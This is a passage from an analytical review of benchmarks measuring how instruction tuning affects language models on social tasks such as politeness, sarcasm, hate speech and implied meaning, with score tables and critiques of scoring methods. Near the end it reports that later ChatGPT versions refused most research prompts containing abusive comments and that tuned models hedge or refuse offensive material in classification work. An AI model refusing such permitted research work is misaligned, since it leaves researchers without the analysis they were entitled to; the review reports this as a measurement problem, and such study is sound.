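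*NormAd* (2024) helps to separate missing knowledge from poor judgement. Models judge whether behaviour in a described situation is socially acceptable, and the prompt supplies the relevant rule, a country with a broader value, or only the country. A model that does well with the rule but badly with only the country probably lacks knowledge of the rule or fails to retrieve it. If it does badly even when given the rule, it has trouble applying it.

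The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "neutral". According to an audit of the benchmark, *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), "neutral" means that the norm is irrelevant to the situation, not that the behaviour is borderline. High accuracy on neutral items is therefore little evidence that a model can handle norms on which people disagree.

*ScopeBench* (2026) separates universal norms, which people broadly uphold across cultures, from those that matter mainly within a particular culture. In *Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?*, Choi, Pei and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between social and cultural knowledge for SocKET, their benchmark of 58 social language tasks, though they note that whether a remark seems polite can depend on culture and gender norms.

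Common sense is knowledge of how the world usually works. In another example from Ruis and colleagues, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work." A reader can tell from common sense that he can't be in both places, but needs a social inference to see that he means his reply as an answer, and perhaps as a gentler one than "no".

Social IQa, the dataset about everyday events in T0's training mixture, mostly tests common sense. Hu and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this type test how models interpret actions and events, whereas their own questions are about what a speaker means. T0's only social training dataset, apart from those on sentiment, therefore gave it little practice in interpreting remarks.

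### Four premises

The argument that instruction tuning will do less for socially nuanced tasks runs as follows:

1. Tuning mainly helps a model recognise a described task and answer it in the expected form.
2. Tuning transfers best to tasks like those in the training mixture, and mixtures contain few social tasks.
3. A short instruction cannot state the context and norms that decide the answer.
4. Training rewards a single answer even where competent people disagree.

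Therefore, gains on socially nuanced tasks fall short.

The premise about recognising tasks rests on evidence such as Kung and Peng's, in which most of the early gain came from giving a permitted label. But even if the premise is true, it could be a reason to expect large gains in social judgement. A base model trained on years of forum quarrels may already represent the difference between teasing and contempt, in which case it may only need to learn to answer with the right label.

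Dey, V Ganesan and colleagues (2024) write in *SOCIALITE-LLAMA* that existing instruction-tuning collections are general-purpose and lack a significant number of social science tasks, which limits what models trained on them can do in that field.

Suitable datasets are also scarce. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Intelligence Data Infrastructure*, classified 480 social datasets published between 2001 and 2023. About 64% were mainly about recognising intentions, beliefs or emotions, while fewer than 4% were mainly about the social situation, and very few of those covered norms. A developer who trained a model on every available dataset would therefore give it much more practice with emotions than with social norms.

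The strongest objection is that a shortage of data can be fixed. Dey and colleagues tuned a Llama 2 model on 20 social tasks, and it improved on five of six related tasks it had not seen. On this view, the problem comes from particular training mixtures, not from instruction tuning itself.

Context is harder to add, since an instruction like "Is this email polite?" leaves out who wrote to whom. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks in SocKET also leave the social context unspecified. Longer instructions help up to a point. For each task in Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues used feedback from three crowd workers to improve the instructions. But even a very clear definition of "toxic" doesn't include information about whether two particular people are old friends.

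One objection to this premise is that a model may not need the prompt to spell out norms it has already learned. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to estimate how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as crying on a bus. Its estimates were closer to the average rating than those of any of the 555 participants, though the participants were giving their own opinions rather than estimating the average. The result supports the objection for shared norms but not for jokes about Dave, because the descriptions involved no private history.

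The way developers usually prepare labels discards disagreement among annotators. If seven of ten annotators call an email rude and the dataset keeps only the majority label, training pushes the model's probability of "rude" towards 1, and the other three annotators' judgements have no effect.

This may be a fault of the labels and not of the training method. If the dataset keeps all ten labels as separate examples, and p is the probability of "rude" out of the two options, the average loss is

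loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, so the same kind of training would push the model towards the annotators' actual split.

The premises about context and disagreement also apply to systems other than instruction-tuned models, and to a person who sees only the email. A supervised baseline can partly compensate for missing context by learning from thousands of labelled examples how these annotators tend to decide without it. It may therefore beat a zero-shot model without being any better at social judgement.

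The argument also does not distinguish between kinds of instruction tuning. Ruis and colleagues found that models tuned on benchmark-level instructions were close to chance on implicatures, while most models they classed as tuned on example-level instructions did much better. The two groups differed in other ways, and OpenAI has not published its exact methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The difference is still a reason not to apply conclusions about FLAN or T0 to every tuned model.

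### Three possible conclusions

"Gains fall short" could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Scores needed |
|---|---|
| Tuning does not help on social tasks | The same model before and after tuning, on social tasks |
| Tuning helps less on social tasks than on others | The same model before and after tuning, on both social and other tasks |
| Tuning helps but leaves a large gap | The model before and after tuning, plus a supervised baseline or people, on the same social examples |

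To show that tuning doesn't help, researchers need a large test and several prompts. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a test of that size could easily miss a modest gain. Researchers should also report how often each model gives a permitted label. Otherwise, a change in formatting could hide an opposite change in judgement.

Comparing gains requires accounting for how much improvement was possible. Suppose tuning raises accuracy from 50% to 65% on politeness and from 50% to 75% on entailment. The politeness gain is smaller, at 15 points against 25. But if people match the politeness labels only 80% of the time and the entailment labels almost always, tuning has closed about half the gap to human performance on both tasks.

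Low scores on social tasks don't show that the gains were small. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored an F1 of 95.0 at classifying what a query was asking for but 67.3 at detecting intended sarcasm. The average crowd worker's score also fell between these tasks, from 82.5 to 64.8. The choice of tasks can widen the gap between social and general benchmarks. Choi and colleagues excluded from SocKET any task on which a small trained BERT model scored above 0.95, so it can't be compared evenly with a general benchmark that kept its easy tasks.

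A large gap between a model and a supervised baseline shows that the model can still improve, but doesn't show how much tuning helped. InstructDial's BART0 model clearly improved with tuning at naming the relation between two speakers, but still scored far below a supervised baseline.

Instruction tuning can also improve a model on one task and worsen it on another. Zhang and colleagues compared BLOOM, an open multilingual model, with a version tuned on the English prompts collected for T0. The tuned version scored 16 points higher on sentiment but more than 5 points lower on humour detection. On both tasks, it still scored far below much smaller supervised baselines.

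## Results on classifying social language

Tuning can raise a model's score on sentiment and lower it on humour, so an overall score for social language depends heavily on which tasks it includes. Much of the evidence comes from two large 2023 studies. SocKET tested several models before and after tuning. The second study, which used tasks from social science, tested only tuned models but examined their mistakes closely.

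### SocKET's tasks and scores

Choi and colleagues drew SocKET's 58 tasks from 35 datasets and wrote a short prompt for each, such as "For the sentence: [text], is it sarcastic?" Most tasks require a label, while others require a rating, a choice between two texts, or a phrase copied from the text, such as the toxic part of a comment. The overall score is a plain average of the task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

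| Category | Tasks | Guessing | Flan-T5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and sarcasm | 5 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Offensiveness | 24 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment and emotion | 13 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Other social factors | 6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trustworthiness | 10 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| All | 58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

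DeBERTa, the supervised baseline, has about 100 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the 11 billion in this version of Flan-T5, but it was trained on examples from each task. Flan-T5 scored a little over halfway between chance and DeBERTa, and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT, did about as well as Flan-T5.

The categories are unequal in size. Offensiveness has 24 tasks, including seven from one hate speech dataset and six from one set of toxic comments. Politeness, empathy, intimacy and complaints share the six tasks under "other social factors". An improvement across the offensiveness tasks therefore raises the overall score four times as much as an equal improvement across the "other social factors" tasks.

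The zero-shot models fell well short of DeBERTa, but the gap did not widen as the tasks became more social. GPT-3.5 came closest, only 0.07 behind, on the tasks about politeness, empathy and intimacy, which depend most on the relationship between the people involved. Trustworthiness was the hardest category for both DeBERTa and the zero-shot models. One of its tasks is to decide whether the sender of a message in the board game Diplomacy is lying. DeBERTa scored only 0.58 on it even after training on thousands of messages, probably because a single message contains so little evidence.

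### The same models before and after tuning

In the main results, T5 scores 0.36, barely above guessing, and Flan-T5 scores 0.55. It would be a mistake to credit tuning with the whole difference, because this T5 has 3 billion parameters and this Flan-T5 has 11 billion. Choi and colleagues list each model at its best-performing size. Their fuller results include pairs of the same size:

| Models | Parameters | Score before | Score after | Usable answers before | Usable answers after |
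|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 0.32 | 0.55 | 64% | 98% |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 0.36 | 0.52 | 44% | 97% |
| BLOOM and BLOOMZ | 7 billion | 0.28 | 0.48 | 91% | 99% |
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.43 | 80% | 100% |
| MPT and MPT-Instruct | 7 billion | 0.39 | 0.25 | 91% | 64% |

The score rose in four of the five pairs, so the claim that tuning does not help on social tasks is wrong as a general rule. The T5 pairs are not perfectly matched, because Google gave T5 extra training in continuing text before tuning it into Flan-T5. The smaller T5's score of 0.36 is also doubtful, so the 11-billion-parameter pair is the safer one to use. On a reduced set of the same test questions, the smaller T5 scored 0.19, while hardly any other model's score changed by more than 0.03.

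Even there, much of the gain comes from giving answers in the permitted form. Choi and colleagues count any answer that is not a permitted label as wrong, and the untuned T5 gave no usable answer 36% of the time. A rough correction is to give T5 the score it would get by guessing wherever its answer was unusable. In humour and sarcasm, for example, 20% of its answers were unusable and guessing scores 0.40, so its score rises by 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.

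| Category | T5 | Usable answers | T5 with guesses added | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and sarcasm | 0.38 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Offensiveness | 0.38 | 74% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment and emotion | 0.14 | 23% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Other social factors | 0.31 | 61% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.36 | 87% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.32 | 64% | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Correcting for answer form reduces the overall gain from 0.23 to about 0.12. This suggests that answer form accounts for roughly half of the improvement, though the correction is crude because F1 scores don't add up the way accuracies do. Sentiment and emotion still show the largest gain. Sentiment is also the most common social task in tuning mixtures, which fits the premise that tuning transfers best to familiar kinds of task.

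BLOOM scored below guessing even though it gave a usable answer 91% of the time, so its low score needs a different explanation. A model can score this low when it favours the wrong label on tasks where one class is rare. If 5 of 100 comments are threats, a program that always answers "no" has a macro-F1 of 0.49 and one that always answers "yes" has a macro-F1 of 0.05, though neither can tell threats from other comments. Some of BLOOMZ's gain may therefore come from a change in which answer the model favours. A base model's score is also an unreliable baseline, since a BLOOM model with less than half as many parameters scored 0.37, well above the larger model.

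A model can give usable answers and still classify poorly. The chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters answered in the permitted form 99% of the time but scored 0.29, while a Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters scored 0.49. MPT-Instruct became worse at giving permitted answers after tuning, perhaps because SocKET's prompts didn't follow the layout it was tuned on. The effect of tuning on these tasks evidently depends on what the tuning data contain, so an average over instruction-tuned models would hide most of the important differences between them.

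### Datasets that Flan-T5 had already seen

Choi and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 did well because it had trained on more than 1,000 tasks. This could mean that broad practice with instructions carries over to social language, or that some of SocKET's datasets were among those tasks.

Flan-T5's training data included at least one SocKET task, the film reviews of SST-2, which have been in Google's mixture since the first FLAN. It probably included several more, because the Flan 2022 collection absorbed Super-NaturalInstructions, whose tasks for detecting irony and offensive language in tweets use the same datasets as SocKET. The irony tweets make up one of the five tasks in humour and sarcasm, where Flan-T5 scored highest.

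Flan-T5's scores are still zero-shot in the sense that the prompts contain no worked examples. But a good score on a dataset used in tuning is closer in kind to DeBERTa's results than to the generalisation to held-out tasks that FLAN's developers set out to test. The overlap also makes the gap between Flan-T5 and DeBERTa look smaller than it would be on tasks new to Flan-T5. Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-3.5 for the same overlap, since the company has not published its training data.

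A cleaner test would be to tune the same T5 again without any dataset that shares a source with SocKET. Until that is done, the 0.55 is best read as the score of a model that had been trained on some, but not all, of these tasks, in unknown proportions.

### Emotion, politeness and empathy

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) asked whether social scientists could use prompted models in place of trained classifiers or human coders. They tested more than a dozen tuned models, from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to GPT-4, on 20 classification tasks with up to 500 examples each. For every task, one of the researchers wrote a prompt and GPT-3.5 paraphrased it four times. The published score is the macro-F1 averaged over all five wordings, which reduces the effect of any single wording.

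The prompts listed the possible answers as lettered options, and for most models the software either restricted answers to those letters or made the letters more likely. The form of the answer should therefore matter less here than in SocKET. But Ziems and colleagues tested no untuned base models, so their results measure the gap that remains after tuning but don't show how much tuning helped.

The supervised baseline in this table is RoBERTa-large, another small model, trained separately for each task.

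| Task | Guessing | Best zero-shot model | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in tweets | 16.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Politeness of requests | 33.3 | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| Whether a text is a joke | 49.5 | 61.3 | 73.1 |
| Whether a speaker holds power | 49.5 | 56.9 | 72.7 |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 50.0 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Type of implicit hate | 16.7 | 32.3 | 62.5 |
| Empathy in replies | 33.3 | 35.9 | 71.6 |
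| Type of figurative language | 25.0 | 62.3 | 99.2 |
| Whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 50.0 | 56.9 | 62.3 |

The best zero-shot model nearly matched the supervised baseline on emotion but barely beat guessing on empathy. On the last two tasks in the table, which are mostly about wording, the best model scored only about halfway between guessing and the baseline. On politeness, it scored about 60% of the way from guessing to the baseline. As in SocKET, the gap between the best model and the baseline depends little on how social the task is.

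The emotion scores probably overstate the models' ability. Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from the Flan family, scored highest, and even a Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters reached 63.8, compared with 50.6 for GPT-4. A model that small seems unlikely to recognize emotion better than GPT-4. Super-NaturalInstructions includes sorting tweets by emotion, so the Flan models may well have learned the labeling conventions of this dataset, or one much like it. The labels are also noisy. When Ziems and colleagues reread 50 tweets that every model had got wrong, they judged that at least 18 were mislabeled.

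Agreement with the human labels followed a similar pattern. The best kappa was 0.65 for emotion, 0.38 for politeness, 0.20 for implicit hate and 0.04 for empathy. It was 0.55 for spotting misinformation in news headlines, slightly above the 0.51 that the dataset's makers reported between human annotators.

### Scores that need checking

The study's full list of model scores and its summary of the best models give different results for two of the social tasks. For politeness, the full list has GPT-4 first with 59.7 and a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 second with 57.2, while the summary gives that Flan-T5 as the best model, with 59.2. For power, where a model reads an editor's comments on Wikipedia and decides whether the editor is an administrator, the full list has Flan-UL2 first with 56.9 and GPT-4 at 42.0, while the summary gives GPT-4 as the best, with 59.7. Someone may have copied a number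 into the wrong row. The conclusion holds in either version, because the supervised baseline leads by at least 13 points on both tasks, but these figures are not reliable enough to rank GPT-4 against Flan.

Some of GPT-4's other scores are too low to be explained by poor judgement. The test sets have equal numbers of examples in each class, so a program that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 33.3 with two classes and 16.7 with three. GPT-4 scored 26.9 on misinformation and 21.2 on word senses, which have two classes, and 6.4 on empathy, which has three. Either it was systematically wrong or, more likely, many of its answers didn't match any of the options. Ziems and colleagues note that models tuned for general use tend to hedge when uncertain and to refuse offensive material. They wrote their prompts to prevent this, but apparently did not always succeed.

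The supervised baselines can fail too. On stance detection, the task of deciding whether a tweet is for or against Donald Trump, GPT-4 scored 76.0 and the trained classifier scored 36.1, barely above the 33.3 expected from guessing. An earlier published classifier had reached 67.8. GPT-4 did well, but most of its 40-point lead was due to the trained classifier's poor performance.

### Familiar labels and expert categories

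Ziems and colleagues reread many of the models' mistakes on four tasks and found that the models had often chosen the safest or most familiar label. The politeness task used requests between Wikipedia editors, which crowd workers had labelled polite, neutral or impolite. The table shows how many requests of each kind the models labelled correctly.

| Model | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
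| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 70.4% | 62.0% | 45.2% |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, 2022) | 43.9% | 82.9% | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.8% | 75.9% | 9.0% |

GPT-3.5 missed nine in ten impolite requests, often labelling them neutral. Its macro-F1 of 51.1 on the task doesn't show this miss rate, which is the number that matters for catching rude emails. The Flan-T5 model found five times as many impolite requests as GPT-3.5 did. Nearly all the requests that all three models misclassified were direct or indirect questions containing "I" or "you". For example, "Could you explain why you deleted this?" has the form of a courteous question but may be impolite.

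In the implicit hate task, every text is hateful, and the model has to sort it into one of six types, including incitement, threats, irony, stereotypes and "white grievance". GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, a slightly older OpenAI model, both chose "stereotypical" far too often, with false-positive rates of 65% and 71%. In the dataset, a stereotype has to attach some characteristic to a group, but the models tended to choose the label whenever a text named a group at all. Of the false positives, 86% contained an identity term.

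Models struggle partly because experts use ordinary words in unusual ways. In the "empathy" task, for example, clinical psychologists labelled how far replies to posts on an online mental-health forum explore the poster's situation. A specific question counts as strong exploration, a general question as weak, and a reply without questions as none, so a warm and thoughtful reply that asks nothing belongs in the lowest class. A model that uses the everyday meaning of empathy will mislabel such a reply, as would most people who had not read the guidelines. The score of 35.9 shows only that models could not apply this scale from a short prompt, and they may still be able to recognise kindness.

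The same study offers some evidence that models understood more than their classification results suggest. In one task, GPT-4 had to explain what an offensive post implies. For example, a post that objects to relaxing hiring standards for the sake of recruiting women implies that female applicants are less able. A hired rater gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 4.1 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 2.9 for reference explanations written by people. These scores come from a single rater and a different dataset, and the references were carelessly written, averaging only 2.6 for fluency. Still, a model that can state the implied insult has got past the literal meaning, though it may lack the rule for assigning that insult to one category rather than another.

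Similar errors occurred on a task with little social content. Models asked to sort figures of speech into sarcasm, simile, metaphor and idiom often labelled similes as metaphors, although words like "as" and "like" identify them. The supervised baseline scored 99.2, probably because it had learned to use those words. Unfamiliar category boundaries are thus a problem for zero-shot classification in general, though they are more common in social science, which has many specialised taxonomies.

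### Adding worked examples

Ziems and colleagues tested each of the six Flan models with three and with five worked examples, which might have clarified the categories. They called the improvements "spotty and inconsistent".

| Task | Flan-UL2, no examples | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| Empathy | 34.7 | 41.5 | 39.6 |
| Implicit hate | 32.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 |
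| Politeness | 53.4 | 43.6 | 53.9 |
| What a comment does in a discussion | 39.6 | 3.6 | 39.1 |

The 3.6 in the last row is the score a program gets on seven equally sized classes if it always gives the same answer, and three other Flan models also fell to 3.6 when given three examples. Something about that prompt must have pushed the models towards a single label. The researchers did no further work on the few-shot prompts, so these results are only weak evidence that examples can't help.

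Worked examples greatly raised the scores of LaMDA-PT, FLAN's base model, mainly by showing what an answer should look like. The Flan models in this study could already produce answers in the right form, so examples could help only by conveying what the categories mean. Five examples can't convey much about six types of implicit hate, some of which have no example. The small gain on empathy is about what one would expect from a few examples of an unfamiliar scale. RoBERTa-large, by contrast, could learn the boundaries between categories from a full training set.

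### Social and other tasks in BIG-Bench Hard

All of SocKET's tasks are social, so it can't show whether tuning helps less with social tasks than with others. BIG-Bench Hard is better suited to that question because it contains both kinds and researchers have run the same PaLM models on it before and after tuning. Three of its 23 tasks call for some social judgement. In one, the model picks which of two nearly identical sentences is sarcastic. In another, it picks which altered version of a film title or band name is funny. In the third, on causal judgement, it predicts whether a typical person would say that somebody caused or intended an outcome.

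The largest PaLM's average gain of 8.8 points is compatible with almost any result on the three social tasks. If those three had not improved, the other 20 would have gained an average of about 10 points. If the three had gained 20 points each, the others would have averaged a gain of about 7. Per-task scores are the right comparison, but they are also imprecise. The sarcasm task has only 178 questions, so a score near 75% has a standard error of about three points.

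The 11-billion-parameter T5 allows a cruder comparison across benchmarks. Tuning on Flan 2022 raised its score by 16 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 on SocKET and more than 25 on MMLU. The prompts for BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU contained worked examples, but SocKET's did not. With the rough correction for unusable answers, SocKET's gain drops to about 12 points, the smallest of the three. The gains are hard to compare, though, because SocKET's scores are mostly F1 while the others are accuracies, and because the benchmarks differ in their room for improvement. A DeBERTa trained on SocKET's own tasks reached only 0.73. Tuning may have helped this model somewhat less on social tasks, but the figures are too rough to be sure.

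### Later models and repeat tests

These scores are for 2023 models and don't show how well current ones perform. Performance on some judgements seems to have improved since then. By 2025, GPT-4.5 could estimate how appropriate Americans find everyday behaviour better than any single participant in the study by Strimling and colleagues. Comparing a model with a trained classifier is also different from comparing it with a person. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 was slightly better than the average crowd worker at detecting intended sarcasm.

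Tahir, Cheng and colleagues published *Evaluating LLMs Capabilities Towards Understanding Social Dynamics* in 2025, but they tested older models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and an early ChatGPT. The models judged comments from Instagram discussions and were also given the earlier comments in each thread, which supplied some of the context that SocKET's single sentences leave out. Fine-tuned models did well at identifying whom a comment was aimed at. Results were mixed for detecting bullying and attempts to stop it.

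Tahir and colleagues also tested whether models understood informal comments by asking for paraphrases and measuring how close these were in meaning to the original. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored about 0.92 and ChatGPT about 0.80, but Llama 2's higher score was misleading because it had often just copied the comment. The researchers noticed this because they also measured how much of the text each model had changed, and they concluded that ChatGPT's paraphrases were better.

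Refusals are another difficulty for anyone repeating these tests. For part of the analysis, the researchers had to rely on answers that ChatGPT gave soon after its release, because later versions refused most of the prompts containing abusive comments. SocKET counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a newer model could score lower than its predecessor on hate speech detection even if it recognises hate speech better.

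A careless test has the opposite effect on base models, making them look worse than they are and exaggerating the gain from tuning. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe an attempt to replicate seven papers that had reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. The replicators found no such improvement, because the original papers had underreported the models' scores before training. The wording of a prompt or a fault in the program that reads the answers can cause this. Reasoning benchmarks don't measure politeness, but the mistake would look the same in SocKET, where the scoring rule rejected a third of the untuned T5's answers.

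Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and build a limited benchmark for their own task, to test the whole procedure from prompt to parsed answer. Using open models would also help researchers study the effects of tuning, because they can run the base and tuned versions on the same examples, look up which datasets the developers used, and count refusals and stray answers separately from misjudgements. With GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, outsiders can count refusals and stray answers but cannot look up the training datasets.

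## Results on implied meaning and other people's beliefs

In the classification tests, models often failed because they lacked the researcher's definition of the boundary between two categories. Tests of implied meaning and of other people's beliefs largely avoid this problem, because their answers are usually "yes", "no" or a location, such as a cupboard, and don't require a coding manual.

### Six hundred indirect answers

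Ruis and colleagues took 600 short exchanges from an existing collection. In each, one person asks a yes-or-no question and the other answers indirectly, as Juan does when he replies to the party invitation with "I have to work". For most models, they used likelihood scoring to compare two endings, "which means no" and "which means yes", so a base model's tendency to ramble doesn't lower its score.

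The researchers worded every exchange in six ways and averaged the results. They could not get probabilities from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they had those two write out "yes" or "no". Twenty native English speakers answered the same questions, with five people assigned to each exchange. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Instructions used in tuning | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
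| GPT-3, 175 billion | None | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere base model, 52 billion | None | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| T0, 11 billion | Benchmark-level | 55.6 | 47.8 | 47.0 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | Benchmark-level | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Cohere tuned model, 52 billion | Example-level | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Example-level | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 | Example-level | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
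| People | | 86.2 | | |

Without examples in the prompt, T0 and Flan-T5 did about as well as GPT-3, which had no tuning. text-davinci-001 was more than 10 points ahead of all three, and GPT-4 came within five points of the average person.

T0 scored 47.0% with five examples in nearly every wording, while BlenderBot, an older chatbot in the same study, scored 53.3% in nearly every wording. The two scores add up to about 100, as they would if one model always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no". T0's few-shot score therefore probably reflects a fixed preference for one word and is weak evidence of how it reads the exchanges.

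GPT-4 reached 86.5%, level with the average person, in a few-shot test where the prompt contained five examples with written-out reasoning and the model reasoned before answering. With this method, it correctly interpreted the exchange "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" "You can't rely on it." The intended answer is yes, there is a bus. Without the reasoning, GPT-4 misinterpreted the exchange in all six wordings. The same method lowered text-davinci-001's score by 7 points.

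Ruis and colleagues also sorted some of the exchanges by how much they depend on context. Understanding the reply "Some." to "You know all these people?" takes hardly any context, because "some" nearly always implies "not all". Understanding "I've gotta get up early." as a reply to "Want to stay for a nightcap?" requires knowing that a late drink makes it harder to get up early. People and most models did worse on the context-dependent exchanges. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mainly from the other kind. The two models were about equal on the 94 context-dependent exchanges, so the overall scores overstate GPT-4's advantage on remarks that need social judgement.

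### Did example-level instructions make the difference?

Ruis and colleagues conclude that tuning on example-level instructions is important for understanding implied meaning. They tested ten models tuned this way, from two companies. These models must have differed in many ways, but they were the only ones in the study with this kind of tuning.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the result. Two smaller versions of text-davinci-001 scored 64.5% and 69.0%. OpenAI never disclosed their sizes, but if they match the GPT-3 models with the same names, at roughly 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, both are smaller than the Flan-T5 model they beat.

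The two Cohere models provide the only matched comparison because, according to Ruis and colleagues, they differ only in the tuning. Without examples, the tuned model led by 1.7 points, less than the variation between prompt wordings. With either one or five examples, it led by about 10 points.

A single example can hardly teach a model to understand hints, so it must have done something simpler. When the researchers gave the tuned model examples with random labels, its accuracy did not fall. They infer that the examples mainly showed it the yes-or-no format. The base model gained much less from the same examples, so the remaining 10-point gap between the models is hard to attribute to the answer format. FLAN's average lead over its base model was only about 5 points when both were given examples. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but this result does not suggest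 that tuning helps less with implied meaning than with ordinary tasks.

The Cohere pair shows that one company's tuning helped. It can't show whether example-level instructions helped more than benchmark-level ones would have, because nobody tuned the same base model on a mixture like FLAN's. Example-level instructions are one plausible cause of the commercial models' better results, but the developers may also have used more varied tasks or better-written answers, and OpenAI trained some of its models on human preferences. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain of the cause, and they suggest separating the effect of varied data from that of the instructions.

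### Flan-T5 on seven kinds of non-literal language

Models with benchmark-level tuning did much better on a different test. Hu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on white lies, indirect requests, irony, evasive replies, metaphors, jokes and whether two sentences belong together, with 20 to 40 questions of each kind. In one, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane answers, "The latte is unbelievable here." The options include the intended meaning (Jane doesn't want to talk about it), the literal one (she thinks the coffee is excellent), and misleading ones, such as that the man makes unbelievable lattes.

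Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters scored above chance on all seven kinds, but the 250-million-parameter version did no better than chance. Hu and colleagues describe the 3-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 as highly accurate, and the best models came near human level on some kinds. The 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct, also tuned on benchmark-level instructions, beat chance on everything except evasive replies.

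Flan-T5's success here is hard to reconcile with its 60.8% on indirect answers, which came from a model nearly four times larger. The tests differ, however. Hu and colleagues supply a story and end the prompt with a numbered list of possible interpretations, so the model only has to recognise the right one. FLAN's training templates contain similar lists. Ruis and colleagues give two lines of conversation and compare the words "yes" and "no", so a model's bias towards one of the words can distort the result. A low score on Ruis and colleagues' test therefore doesn't show that benchmark-level tuning leaves a model unable to interpret hints.

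When the larger models were wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning of a sentence instead of what the speaker meant by it, and seldom chose a false lead. They did worst on jokes, irony and evasive replies, in which speakers break listeners' normal expectations. text-davinci-002 picked the intended punchline only 55% of the time, though its wrong choices tended to be the slapstick ending rather than the dull ones.

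High accuracy on these questions may not require following the story. Hu and colleagues shuffled all the words of each story but left the question and options intact. The three best models still did reasonably well on most kinds of question, with metaphor as the main exception. But the same models were much less accurate on irony when the story was removed. They evidently needed the story's words, but often didn't need them in order. In the example of the father in the car, the word "fighting" next to "pleasant" may be enough to suggest that he isn't pleased. The researchers didn't give the shuffled stories to people, so we don't know how much a person could work out from the same words.

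The study shows little about what tuning adds. Its only base model was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, far too small for a fair comparison, and Hu and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of different kinds of training.

### Base and tuned models on PUB

*PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark, compares base and tuned models directly. It contains 28,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 tasks. Ten are about implied meaning, including sarcasm and figures of speech. The other four are about what a speaker takes for granted and what words such as "here" or "the chisel" refer to.

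The chat versions of Llama 2 did slightly better than the base versions on most tasks. Their advantage was clearest among the smaller models, and at the largest size, 70 billion parameters, the two versions performed about equally. Flan-T5 outperformed T5 by a much wider margin, though both have 11 billion parameters, and it approached human performance on many of the tasks.

The shrinking advantage is weak evidence that tuning does nothing for a large model's social understanding, because the scoring method favours a small gap. Sravanthi and colleagues ran each open model with and without three worked examples, and with two ways of determining its answer, then reported the best result for each task. Worked examples remove much of a base model's disadvantage. The comparison therefore shows that the large base model already had most of the ability, but not that the two versions would do equally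 well zero-shot.

The benchmark also shows that this ability was fragile. Sravanthi and colleagues built two tasks from the same figures of speech. In one, the model decides whether a second speaker agrees with the first. In the other, the second speaker begins with a word like "yes" or "true", and the model decides whether the agreement is sincere or sarcastic. Models with more than 13 billion parameters averaged about 13 points lower on the sarcasm task, while people did equally well on both. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model labelled the reply "True, Reading the book is a fun little jog" as sarcastic, although the first speaker had praised the book as a quick, entertaining read.

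Hints had a similar effect. The models' accuracy on figures of speech was about 20 points lower when the hint explained why the wrong reading was wrong than when it explained why the right reading was right. People's accuracy differed by only 1 point. Hints explaining the right reading shared more words with the correct option, so the models may have been matching words. The human scores come from three graduates answering 100 questions per task, which is enough to show a contrast this large but not to measure human accuracy precisely.

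### Social IQa and ToMi

Implied meaning depends partly on what the speaker believes and wants. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested models' understanding of beliefs and wants more directly, using Social IQa and ToMi, a set of questions about computer-generated stories. The stories are like the one about Tom's cake, with extra sentences that don't affect the answer. Some ToMi questions ask where an object really is or was. Others ask where a character will look for it, or where one character thinks another will look.

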